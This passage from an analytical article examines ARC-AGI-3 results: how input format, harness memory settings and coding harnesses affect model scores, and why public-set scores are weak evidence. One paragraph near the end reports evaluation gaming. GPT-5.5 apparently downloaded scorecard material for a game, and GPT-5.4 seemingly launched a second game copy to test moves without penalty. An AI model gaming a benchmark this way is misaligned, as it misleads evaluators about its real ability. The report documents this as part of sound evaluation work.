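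The scores of 38.3% and 65.82% come from separate studies, so they can be compared only roughly. Han and colleagues had also raised the limits on actions and time by that stage, but this added only about four points in their image runs. The images may well account for some of the remaining gap of more than 20 points.

When Han and colleagues switched the full VISTA harness back to text frames, the score stayed about the same, though the model used slightly more actions and 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. A model that couldn't make out objects in text should have scored much worse. VISTA's tools for inspecting old frames may have made up for some of the difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol could clearly manage with text when it had enough support.

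Images can lose fine detail because each image token represents about 13 cells. Adding a tool that reports exact colour values raised VISTA's score from 94.10% to 99.00%. Redrawing the games in 3D, which makes them harder to read, lowered it to 84.12%.

Models from around the time of the launch had more trouble with exact detail. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested how well three models could copy out pictures of 15-by-15 grids. When the pictures showed the cells as printed characters, Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of them right and Gemini got 84%. When the cells were plain black or white squares, accuracy fell to between 60% and 73%. At least 58% of the cells in every grid were empty, so a model could have scored close to 60% by calling every cell empty.

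*ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (jyesawtellrickson, 2025) found that models could describe a game scene well but tended to treat an object as unmoved if it had shifted by only a few pixels. Switching the launch models to images might therefore have replaced one reading problem with another.

### A launch model with both formats

In October 2026, Banwait ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the launch models, on the first level of ls20. When given the frame as numbers, the model spent 200 to 300 actions running into walls and never finished. With an image and the same prompt, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, against a human baseline of about 10. The size of the effect is uncertain because Banwait describes this as a single trial, which should produce exact counts, but reports ranges.

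The direction of the result is plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cleared all five of the public games that Battleday and colleagues rebuilt as short strings of text. Together, the two experiments suggest that the model struggled with very long grids, not with text in general.

On a harder level of ls20, Gemini failed even with the image, using up its actions on objects that did nothing. When Banwait added a briefing that explained the objects and mechanics, Gemini won in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had failed only because it misperceived the scene. But the briefing supplied the rules, which players are supposed to discover for themselves. The trial shows that Gemini could carry out a solution once it had been given the rules, not that misperception caused its earlier failure.

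Banwait's disagreement with ARC Prize is partly about terminology. Banwait's term "perceptual misinduction" covers any wrong belief about what an object is or does, including much of what ARC Prize would call a false world model. In one run of Sarbloh, Banwait's own system, 72% of the points it failed to earn were lost on levels it didn't finish. Banwait blames perceptual misinduction for all of that loss, but the figure includes levels left unfinished for any reason.

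The same problem affects Banwait's test of nine ways to present a frame. Banwait graded them on the opening frames of ls20 and r11l, using a 28-point answer key that included which object the player controls and what the goal is. A plain text encoding got 3 points and a schematic map got 8. A map with guesses about each object's role got 20, and a version that added computed facts about the layout got 25. Most of the improvement came with the guesses about objects' roles, and a model could read every cell correctly without knowing those roles.

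Looking at a frame often isn't enough to answer such questions. Banwait's software recovered the grid perfectly from screenshots of 23 other games, but it correctly guessed which object the player controlled in only 6 of the 14 that used the keyboard. In full runs of the public games, Sarbloh averaged 59.4% without the map and briefing and 63.5% with them. Its model could write code in both runs, which gave it another way to read the frames. Even so, 4.1 points is a small gain from addressing what Banwait considers the main bottleneck.

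### Image input in the competition

The best-known report in favour of images comes from Tufa Labs. Its system, The Duck, gives the model each frame as both an image and a text grid, along with a tool for zooming in on regions, and the model can use either format. According to ARC Prize, the team said its gains came from image input and better base models, and that hand-crafted tools hurt performance.

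This is useful testimony from people who tried many designs, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two causes. The gains were also small in absolute terms. Banwait lists scores on the hidden competition games of 1.21% for The Duck and 0.87% for Reki, both of which worked from images. They used small models under tight computing limits, so a frontier model might have gained more.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), one member of the Tufa team said that even small language models recognise a maze from either an image or a text grid. Another said that agents often decide the goal is to run the energy bar down to its minimum, which shows that they found the bar but misjudged its meaning.

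ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness show that receiving frames as text isn't enough to keep a model's score near zero. Weaker models may still have wasted many actions because they had trouble reading the text, as Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have done on the first level of ls20.

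## What the models forgot between moves

A model that reads a frame correctly must also remember what it concluded, which ARC Prize's setup made hard. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in longer games, also deleted the oldest part of the record. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that these two features, rather than the model itself, caused much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confused play.

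### How the Standard harness handled memory

A reasoning model thinks in private before it writes a reply. The Standard harness keeps only the reply, so each turn goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the prompt, the record of the game so far and the newest frame.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply that names an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply and the resulting frame to the record. It leaves out the private reasoning, so the model never sees it again.
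4. If the record has grown beyond 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages until it fits. This is called rolling truncation.

A model that replies with only the name of a key sees on its next turn what it pressed but not why. It has to interpret the game again and may reach a different conclusion. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as having to "figure out the game anew" with each action.

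Rolling truncation starts to matter early in a game. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the window holds about 42 frames at one character per cell, or about half as many if a space or comma separates the cells. Han and colleagues add up the human baselines for all the levels in each game and get 171 actions for cd82, 1,339 for lf52, and an average of 685 across the 25 public games. With 42 frames, a model playing at human pace would start to lose the opening moves of cd82 about a quarter of the way through, and by the end of lf52 it would have only the last 3% of the game. Animations shorten the record further because each one adds several frames.

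A model can get around both losses by writing what it has learned in its replies and repeating it before the old copy drops out, but the harness doesn't require this. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, any reply that contains the name of an available action is accepted, so "ACTION1" alone is enough.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's review of GPT-5.5 prompted them to look at some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and they saw it spend a long time reasoning about each action while making little progress.

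They then ran the public games through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface for developers, with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from earlier turns available in later ones. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary, whereas rolling truncation cuts off the beginning. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and says it trains its models to work this way.

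The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. It also won all six levels of cd82, a game that no frontier model on the leaderboard had beaten.

Once GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier reasoning, it thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also followed more coherent strategies. Its score rose while its token use fell, which suggests that its main problem had been losing its reasoning between moves rather than thinking too little. OpenAI says rolling truncation also has a smaller drawback, because the model spends much of the game with a nearly full context window, which can slightly impair its performance.

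OpenAI had an interest in a better score. It changed both settings but reported only their combined effect. It also ran only the public games, so its 38.3% can't replace the 7.8% that ARC Prize verified on the semi-private set.

The Decoder mixed up the two sets when it reported that 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That figure, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives as 30.16%, is the verified score on the hidden games. Han and colleagues used ARC Prize's results for individual games to calculate that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public set. On the same games, then, Opus 5 in ARC Prize's own setup was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's settings. (ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, but both models scored higher on them.)

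### Was the setup fair?

ARC Prize told OpenAI in reply, as it had said at launch, that official scores come from one standardised setup without provider-specific settings, so that models are compared fairly.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always depends on the interface, harness and prompt as well as the model, even when nobody has tuned them. A model that has always had access to its earlier reasoning has had little reason to learn to write everything down. A generic harness that removes this reasoning tests the model under conditions that ChatGPT and Codex users don't encounter. OpenAI adds that its models had previously scored surprisingly low on another public benchmark because the harness dropped their reasoning.

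Another, narrower complaint, which The Decoder calls the sticking point, is that ARC Prize may have reached OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, a setup that was supposed to be the same for everyone gave Claude an advantage. The Decoder doesn't say whether Claude's runs used those features.

In his response, Chollet gave OpenAI most of what it wanted. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that description. Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" in letting providers use different settings, but said this was acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

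The same conclusion follows from Kamradt's rule that whatever a developer builds behind its public interface counts as part of the model. OpenAI offers both settings through that interface, so by this rule ARC Prize had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol with part of it switched off.

The Standard harness removes much of what a model has learned during a game, so it is a poor test of whether the model can learn as it plays. It is still a reasonable way to compare how well models cope with very little support.

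ARC Prize now reports scores from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter separately, and its testing policy requires a label on each. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It says this harness supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to keep, but that information is enough only if the model writes down what matters before the relevant frames disappear.

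### GPT-6 Astra in both setups

ARC Prize published its first large comparison of the two setups in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Like OpenAI's experiment, the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before replying:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
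|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort had a large effect on scores in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model in the Standard harness has to rebuild much of its understanding on every move, so its score depends on how much it can work out in a single turn. In the Provider Adapter, it can build that understanding over many turns, so a little thinking on each turn is enough.

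The costs fit this explanation. Runs with the Provider Adapter cost less at every level of effort, between $17,332 and $23,457, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 in the Standard harness. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Liu and colleagues also found that Astra lost its grasp of mechanics far more often in the Standard harness, which again suggests a problem with memory.

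In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, but it might arise because the harness keeps the model's visible replies and discards its private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply. With low effort, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning and be lost, and the model may not do enough of it each turn to make up for the loss. The difference could also be due to chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

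The last row also suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the improvement. If the "none" setting produces no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter has none to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from summarising the history instead of cutting it off. The setups may differ in other ways, though, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI's system carries from one request to the next.

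OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9% score. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

Constantin is right about the comparison, but the headline goes too far, because the model made a large difference as well as the setup. With retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3%, on easier games. In the Standard harness, which discarded both models' private reasoning, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

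### Losing the record and losing the reasoning

Models from other developers also score lower in the Standard harness. The best Standard result in Faisal's December report is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for the same model, so that score presumably comes from the Provider Adapter. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports that Google's September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, won 9 of the 25 public games in the Provider Adapter and none in the Standard harness.

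OpenAI and ARC Prize had changed everything at once. To find out which difference between the setups mattered most, Lencevicius also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through two intermediate versions on the public games ft09, sb26, r11l and cd82. One difference is that the Standard prompt invites the model to put notes in its replies, while the Provider Adapter's prompt does not.

| Setup | When the history gets too long | Prompt invites notes | Keeps private reasoning | Average score |
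|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Drops the oldest turns | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summaries and notes | Summarises | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries only | Summarises | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarises | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing rolling truncation with summaries raised the average score by 54 points, even though the harness still discarded the model's private reasoning. No longer inviting the model to write notes then lowered the average by 27 points, and keeping the private reasoning raised it by more than that. Notes and retained reasoning therefore seem to serve much the same purpose. The model did well when either could preserve its conclusions, and much worse when only the summaries could.

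The results varied by game. In ft09, the model won all six levels with summaries and notes and in the Provider Adapter, but only three with summaries alone. In sb26, summaries alone were enough. In r11l, the model won two of six levels in all four setups, so something other than forgetting must have stopped it.

These numbers are rough, because Lencevicius counted only one run for each game and setup. The model played ft09 twice in the Standard harness and scored 58.2 the first time and 18.1 the second. Counting the better run would raise the Standard average only to 19.3, so the gain from summaries would still be large. The benefit of retained reasoning is much less certain. An earlier ft09 run with summaries alone scored 71.4 before the summariser returned nothing and ended the run. Lencevicius replaced it with a run that scored 18.1. Counting the earlier run instead would reduce retained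 reasoning's share of the gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter from 57% to 35%.

Lencevicius also chose games in which earlier runs had shown a big difference between the two setups, so the average gain on other games is probably smaller. The summarising versions had a longer window as well, because they measured its limit in tokens rather than characters, but the model still filled it about every six moves.

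Forgetting can also use up time. Depending on the game, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically took 51 to 176 seconds per move in the Standard harness and 9 to 32 seconds in the Provider Adapter. Two of the four Standard runs reached the 12-hour limit before the model had finished the game or run out of actions.

Han and colleagues found a smaller benefit from summaries when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol images instead of text. The score rose from 51.66% to 65.82% when they let the model play in one continuous conversation, with the history summarized when it got too long. Adding two files for notes raised it to 70.05%. The largest gain, to 94.10%, came from letting the model look up any earlier frame and enlarge parts of it. With this tool, halving the context window from 200,000 tokens to 100,000 lowered the final score by only 0.4 points.

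A separate experiment by Lencevicius helps to explain why. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, played short text episodes in which it learned a fact early on and needed it later to choose between ten options. By then, the harness had dropped the part of the conversation that contained the fact. The model chose correctly in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 (7.5%) when it couldn't, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, also chose correctly in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up, and in none when it couldn't.

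In ARC-AGI-3's games, a model can recheck some facts it has forgotten but not others. If it forgets what a key does, it can press the key again, though the extra action counts against its score. But it can't go back to an earlier level to see how something worked there, because resetting only restarts the current one. Forgetting an earlier level could be especially damaging on late levels, which combine mechanics that earlier levels introduced one at a time.

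Inviting GPT-6 Luna to take notes raised its success rate only from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact it needed in 21.5% of the episodes, and it answered correctly in all of those. It usually failed to record that fact, perhaps because it didn't yet know which details it would need.

### Can forgetting explain the launch scores?

Two of the launch models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had even less memory than GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize disclosed on 1 June that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had replied with only an action and no written reasoning. The original prompt only implied that a reply would carry over to the next turn. Both models therefore played with a record of frames and key presses but almost none of the conclusions they had drawn from them.

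ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that they could carry context forward in their replies. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that doing so would cost $40,000. The six are probably the four launch models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have done better with the new prompt.

But the two launch models that did leave notes, Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, failed as well. Opus 4.6 had the highest of the four revised launch scores and Grok 4.20 had the lowest. Differences this small mean little, but if missing notes had been the main problem, both models should have been clearly ahead of the other two. The new prompt didn't solve the problem either. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 0.32% in July, six weeks after the change, according to ARC Prize's results table.

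The launch models also failed on early levels, where forgetting seems to do the least harm. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games, the model won 83% of the first and second levels it reached in the Standard harness and 94% in the Provider Adapter. From the fourth level on, it won 58% and 84%. Lencevicius warns that these rates largely reflect where each run stopped, so they can't prove that the harm grows with depth. But the Standard harness results do show that a capable model can win most early levels without its private reasoning, which the launch models rarely did.

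Forgetting may still have hurt weaker models more on those levels. The first level of ls20 takes people about 10 actions, so a competent player finishes it before the harness drops any frames, but a model that spends 200 actions there loses the early ones. A model that can't work out much in a single turn is also set back more by having to start again each time, as Astra was at low effort.

A direct test would give a launch model retained reasoning and compaction and change nothing else. OpenAI ran its experiment only on GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.5's failures had prompted it. If the two settings had tripled the launch scores, as they did GPT-5.6 Sol's, the best score would have risen from 0.50% to about 1.5%. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for a weaker model, but the gain would have to be far larger to bring a launch model near the average human tester.

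The experiments that gave spring models a better memory also changed other things. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared all five of Battleday and colleagues' text games in a harness that preserved its reasoning, but those games used short strings of text instead of the grid. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that combined a memory system with code that simulated each game. GPT-5.5 won 118 of the 183 public levels and scored 50.2% in that harness, but the code may have contributed as much as the memory.

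## What tools, code and written game models added

Better memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Harnesses that also let a model write and run code raised scores much more, and several had come close to 100% by the end of July 2026. GPT-5.4, one of the launch models, scored 0.20% in ARC Prize's own test but 53.72% on the public games in a harness built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. But such harnesses change many things at once, and the code may not be the most important change.

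### Playing a game by writing a copy of it

A coding harness lets the model save files and run Python programs as well as send moves to the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, by SingularityNET researcher Sergey Rodionov, describes a design in which the model's main task is to write a program that behaves like the game.

Suppose a model is playing ls20, in which the player has to turn a key until it matches the goal. After a few moves, the model writes a program that stores the position of the player's square and the orientation of the key. The program has a rule for each mechanic the model has inferred: pressing up moves the square five cells unless a wall is in the way, stepping on the white plus turns the key, and entering the goal with a matching key wins the level. The program also draws the frame that these rules predict.

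The model then tests the program on moves it has already made. A checking tool starts from the level's first frame, feeds the recorded actions to the program and compares each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell. This uses no actions, because the tool sends nothing to the game. In the ls20 run that Banwait logged, the first key press changed 50 cells on the board and two in a gauge. A program that only moved the square would get the two gauge cells wrong and fail the check, so the model would have to work out what the gauge does.

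The check can also expose a wrong theory even when the model wins the level. The small Qwen model that Aioanei and colleagues studied won the level although it misinterpreted the white plus as an item it had collected. A program based on that theory would have left the key unchanged, but the recorded frame showed that the key had turned.

Once the program reproduces the game's past behavior, the model can use it to plan. The key in ls20 has 96 possible states, and a square that moves five cells at a time has at most 144 positions on the screen. Ignoring the gauge, there are fewer than 14,000 combinations, which a computer can quickly search for the shortest route to a win. Rudakov and colleagues' graph program couldn't complete the third level of the same game because it had to explore by making real moves.

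Another tool carries out the model's plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real frame differs from the predicted one. On a later level, for example, the square might cross a colour-changing tile that the program treats as ordinary floor. The key changes colour, the frames no longer match, and the tool cancels the remaining moves. The model then adds a rule for the tile, replays the whole record and plans again.

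A program can pass the replay check and still be wrong about situations that haven't come up. If the key happened to turn on the seventh move, the rule "turn the key on move seven" fits that attempt as well as a rule about the plus. Rodionov's harness therefore repeatedly prompts the model to replace special cases with general rules. It also forbids the model to load recorded frames into the part of the program that predicts what happens next, since the program could then pass the check by copying them.

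### Rodionov's test of the parts

With GPT-5.4, this agent scored 41.29% on the public games and finished eight of them. To find out which parts mattered, Rodionov ran an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular components. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, from July, compares four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

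- The text version keeps a written description of the game.
- The program version also has to maintain a working program of the game, which the model can organise as it likes.
- The simplification version adds regular requests to make the program simpler and more general.
- The verification version adds a fixed structure for the program, the checking tools and an instruction to reproduce the recorded frames exactly.

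All four versions could run Python at any time. The text version could write a short script to solve a particular problem, but it didn't have to build and maintain a copy of the game. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 played each of the 25 public games once with every version, at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
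| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The GPT-5.4 results matter most for explaining the launch scores. The model's worst score in Rodionov's study is about 150 times its ARC Prize score, although ARC Prize used the harder hidden games. At its best, it won 138 of the 183 levels and finished 12 games. That is slightly above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, but the testers had to stop after 30 minutes, while the median run in the study took almost four and a half hours.

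GPT-5.4 finished all six levels of the game cd82 in seven of its eight runs with Rodionov's harness. OpenAI had found that no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level.

GPT-5.4 still did badly on some games. It won no levels of sc25 in five of eight runs. In six of eight runs on bp35, which few people finished either, it won only the first level.

Having to maintain a program made little difference on its own. The program version beat the text version in only one of the four comparisons, by 4 points, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort it scored almost 8 points lower. Rodionov suggests that building the program took effort away from solving the game.

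Asking the model to simplify helped in three of the four settings. It didn't help GPT-5.4 at high effort, perhaps because repeated rewriting does harm when a model doesn't yet have a stable account of the game. The verification version scored highest in all four settings, beating the simplification version by 0.6 to 8.6 points, but it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version.

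A better model usually helped more than a better harness. Averaged across the four harness versions, GPT-5.5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-5.4 at the same effort, and extra high effort added about 14 points for either model. The gap between the best and worst harness versions in a given setting was 5 to 14 points.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, because each score comes from one run per game. In r11l, GPT-5.5 at extra high effort won only one of six levels with the verification version, but won all six with the text and simplification versions. That run lowered the verification version's average by up to 3.8 points, more than twice its lead over the simplification version. In a set of runs that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the verification agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61.

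Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated harness. At maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 levels and scored 95.97%, using 10,111 actions against a human baseline of 17,135. The verification version scored 98.77%. The gap was wider at extra high effort, where the text version scored 92.34% and the verification version scored 98.97%. Rodionov concludes that a strong enough model doesn't need to write a program of the game to finish the public set, though writing one can make it more efficient and reliable.

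### What all the versions had in common

Every version Rodionov tested had code, so the results don't show that code was unnecessary. The harness differed from the Standard harness in several ways besides code, so we can't tell whether code caused the increase over ARC Prize's scores.

Codex let the model continue one long conversation and keep files throughout a game, so the model didn't have to work out the game again on every move. GPT-5.4 probably gained a lot from this alone, since it had left itself no notes in ARC Prize's launch test. The harness also supplied images of the frames alongside the text.

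The instructions were much fuller than ARC Prize's short prompt. They told the model that the game had several levels, that later levels usually extended earlier mechanics, and that the same actions from the same starting point would always have the same result. They also told it to use as few moves as possible, which ARC Prize doesn't. When the model lost an attempt, the harness prompted it to explain why before trying again. All this gave the model a method and a good deal of information about the kind of task it faced, but not the rules of any particular game.

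Rodionov also let the model take up to 1,500 actions on one level before stopping a run, while ARC Prize's cut-off can be fewer than 100 actions on an early level. A slow start was therefore much less likely to end one of Rodionov's runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the same 25 games give a rough idea of how much tools, code and written game models add beyond memory. It scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's setup, 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and 95.97% with Rodionov's text version. The last increase is the largest, but it combines the effects of code, files, images, fuller instructions and a looser limit on actions, which no experiment has fully separated.

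### Other harnesses on the public games

On launch day, Symbolica AI reported 36% on the public games using Opus 4.6. That was far above every official launch score, and people quickly used it to argue that ARC Prize had tested the models unfairly. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes Symbolica's harness, Arcgentica, as a manager that never plays the game itself. It hands tasks to other copies of a model, which return short summaries, so the manager can keep track of the overall plan without filling its context window.

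Memory and code tools don't guarantee a good result, however. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and gave it both. Its community leaderboard lists a score of only 5.2% on the public games for Opus 4.7 with this harness. The same model scored 46.82% in Wu and colleagues' harness. How a harness organises a model's work evidently matters, even when the lists of tools look similar.

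*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) offers one explanation of what makes the difference. Its system lets a model save useful Python routines, called skills, and reuse them. After each win or loss, and at regular intervals in between, a separate model call reviews the record and updates the skills, notes and instructions. Each note has a confidence rating from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a repeatedly confirmed fact. These ratings should help prevent the mistake made by Wu and colleagues' early agent, which recorded a guess as a confirmed rule.

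With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the launch models, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and won 64 levels. Hermes, a comparable general-purpose agent, scored 8.25% with the same model, although it won 70 levels. Continual Harness made 62% of its moves using saved skills. Hermes made 18,717 tool calls and used 86% of them to run code, but only about 13 calls saved a skill or a memory, so it kept rewriting programs it had already written.

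Karten attributes Continual Harness's efficiency to its saved skills and regular review of the record. This conclusion comes from studying the runs, without testing the harness with either feature removed. The stopping rules also differed, with Continual Harness stopping a level after five times the human baseline and Hermes allowed up to 10,000 actions. This difference exaggerates the efficiency gap on completed levels, where Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times the baseline and Hermes 15.30 times. It can't explain Continual Harness's higher score, because the extra actions could only have helped Hermes.

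The teams behind the highest scores disagreed about whether a model should write the game as a program. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, turned each frame into objects and variables, wrote the rules as a program and used that program to plan. They reported scores of 98.98% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

NVIDIA (2026) reports a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5, without using a program that models the game. The company had developed its agent, AVO, to speed up code for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of what it has tried, and a supervisor steps in when the agent stops making progress. It completed the public set in 6,624 actions, fewer than the 7,542 that VISTA, the image-based harness, needed with the same model. Opus 5 received only text with AVO, so it didn't need images to win these games.

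NVIDIA claims in its headline that AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's hidden games, but AVO played the public ones. Opus 5 had already scored about 41% on those in ARC Prize's setup. NVIDIA warns that the two figures don't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning effort and the test setup also differed.

A simpler harness sometimes did better than an elaborate one. DreamTeam, also from researchers at NVIDIA, used six cooperating agents and thousands of lines of supporting code, and scored 38.1%. The same group then replaced it with one agent and a 50-line set of instructions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that this version scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness still required the model to state a prediction with every batch of moves. Some of the gain must have come from the newer model, but the extra agents and code clearly weren't essential.

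In a design called PRO-LONG, the model searches a log of the whole game. According to Strands Agents, this design also did about as well as Schema while using one-sixth to one-quarter as many billed tokens.

These are the main public-set results:

| Harness | Model | Score | Keeps a program of the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcgentica | Opus 4.6 | 36% | Not required |
| Continual Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.54% | Saves reusable routines |
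| Rodionov's verification version | GPT-5.4 | 53.72% | Yes |
| Rodionov's verification version | GPT-5.5 | 74.78% | Yes |
| Rodionov's text version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.97% | No |
| Schema | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Yes |
| AVO | Opus 5 | 100% | No |

The developers reported all of these scores themselves. The first three rows show that three of the four launch models could win many levels with the right support. The last three rows suggest that strong models could do very well with or without a program of the game.

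### Why public scores are weak evidence

The Decoder reports that the foundation warns against treating results on its community leaderboard as evidence of progress towards AGI. The scores are self-reported and the public games are easier, but there are other good reasons for the warning too.

Some developers gave their systems more than one attempt at a game. Schema first played every game with one model, then replayed any game that scored below 80 with another model or more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. If a system has an even chance of scoring 40 or 100 on a game, one attempt averages 70. Replaying the game after a 40 and keeping the higher score raises the average to 85, even if the odds are the same on the second attempt. Zeng and colleagues disclosed this rule, but it means Schema's 98.98% isn't comparable with scores from single runs. Rodionov and Karten used one run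 per game.

A harness can become fitted to the public games without containing any of their rules, because its developers revise it after seeing where it fails and keep the version that scores best. Rodionov says that most of the work on the May agent used ls20. An extreme example is ARC Prize's own entry on the community leaderboard, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%. ARC Prize describes it as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The entry looks like a joke, but it shows that a high score may reflect what people put into the harness.

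Newer models may have learned about the games in training. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later Claude models came out after ARC Prize published the 25 games, so their training data could have included descriptions, recordings or solutions. Hiding a game's name makes it harder for a model to recall this material, but the model might still recognise the game from its screen.

Models with internet access can find help with a game even if they don't remember it. In an early version of Rodionov's harness, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for dc22. In an older run, GPT-5.4 seems to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without having them count against it. Rodionov threw out those results, removed all references to ARC and the games' names, and cut off general internet access before running the tests described above.

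GPT-5.4's results are less open to these objections than the others. The model came out before the launch, when only the three preview games were public. With the verification version at extra high effort, it averaged 57.8% on those three games and 53.2% on the other 22, so early exposure explains very little of its score.

The public games' lower difficulty probably can't explain it either. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private set in ARC Prize's setup, a steeper relative drop than GPT-5.6 Sol's or Opus 5's. If GPT-5.4's score of 53.72% fell by the same proportion, the model would still score about 16% on the hidden games, some 80 times its actual result. This estimate is rough because a harness may fail more often on games its developer hasn't seen.

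### Small models on the hidden games

The 2026 competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, provides stronger evidence that coding agents can handle unfamiliar games. The games were hidden, and the systems ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up or call a frontier model. The teams used open-weight models, which anyone can download, on limited hardware.

Early results were poor. The Duck, Tufa Labs' June entry, scored 1.21%. According to ARC Prize, its harness turns the game state into Python variables, and the model Qwen 3.6 27B reasons about them, runs code, takes an action and looks at the result. The Duck was the only one of the three prizewinning entries that wrote code. Reki scored 0.87% without writing code, so access to code gave The Duck at most a small advantage in absolute terms.

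One weakness of The Duck was that it dropped its oldest messages as the history grew, much as the Standard harness did. ARC Prize does not mention any additional training of the model in its account.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs' winning entry scored 72.56%, 60 times The Duck's score in June, so the system had probably changed a great deal. This rise within a few months, under the competition's constraints, shows that a system didn't need a frontier model to do well on games its developers had never seen.

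*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. "Public" means that everyone could see the scores during the contest, not that the system played the 25 public games. Kaggle uses a separate private leaderboard for the final ranking, so this score doesn't mean that Frieder's system was better than the winner. A team's best public score also tends to be slightly inflated, because the team can submit many versions and report the highest result.

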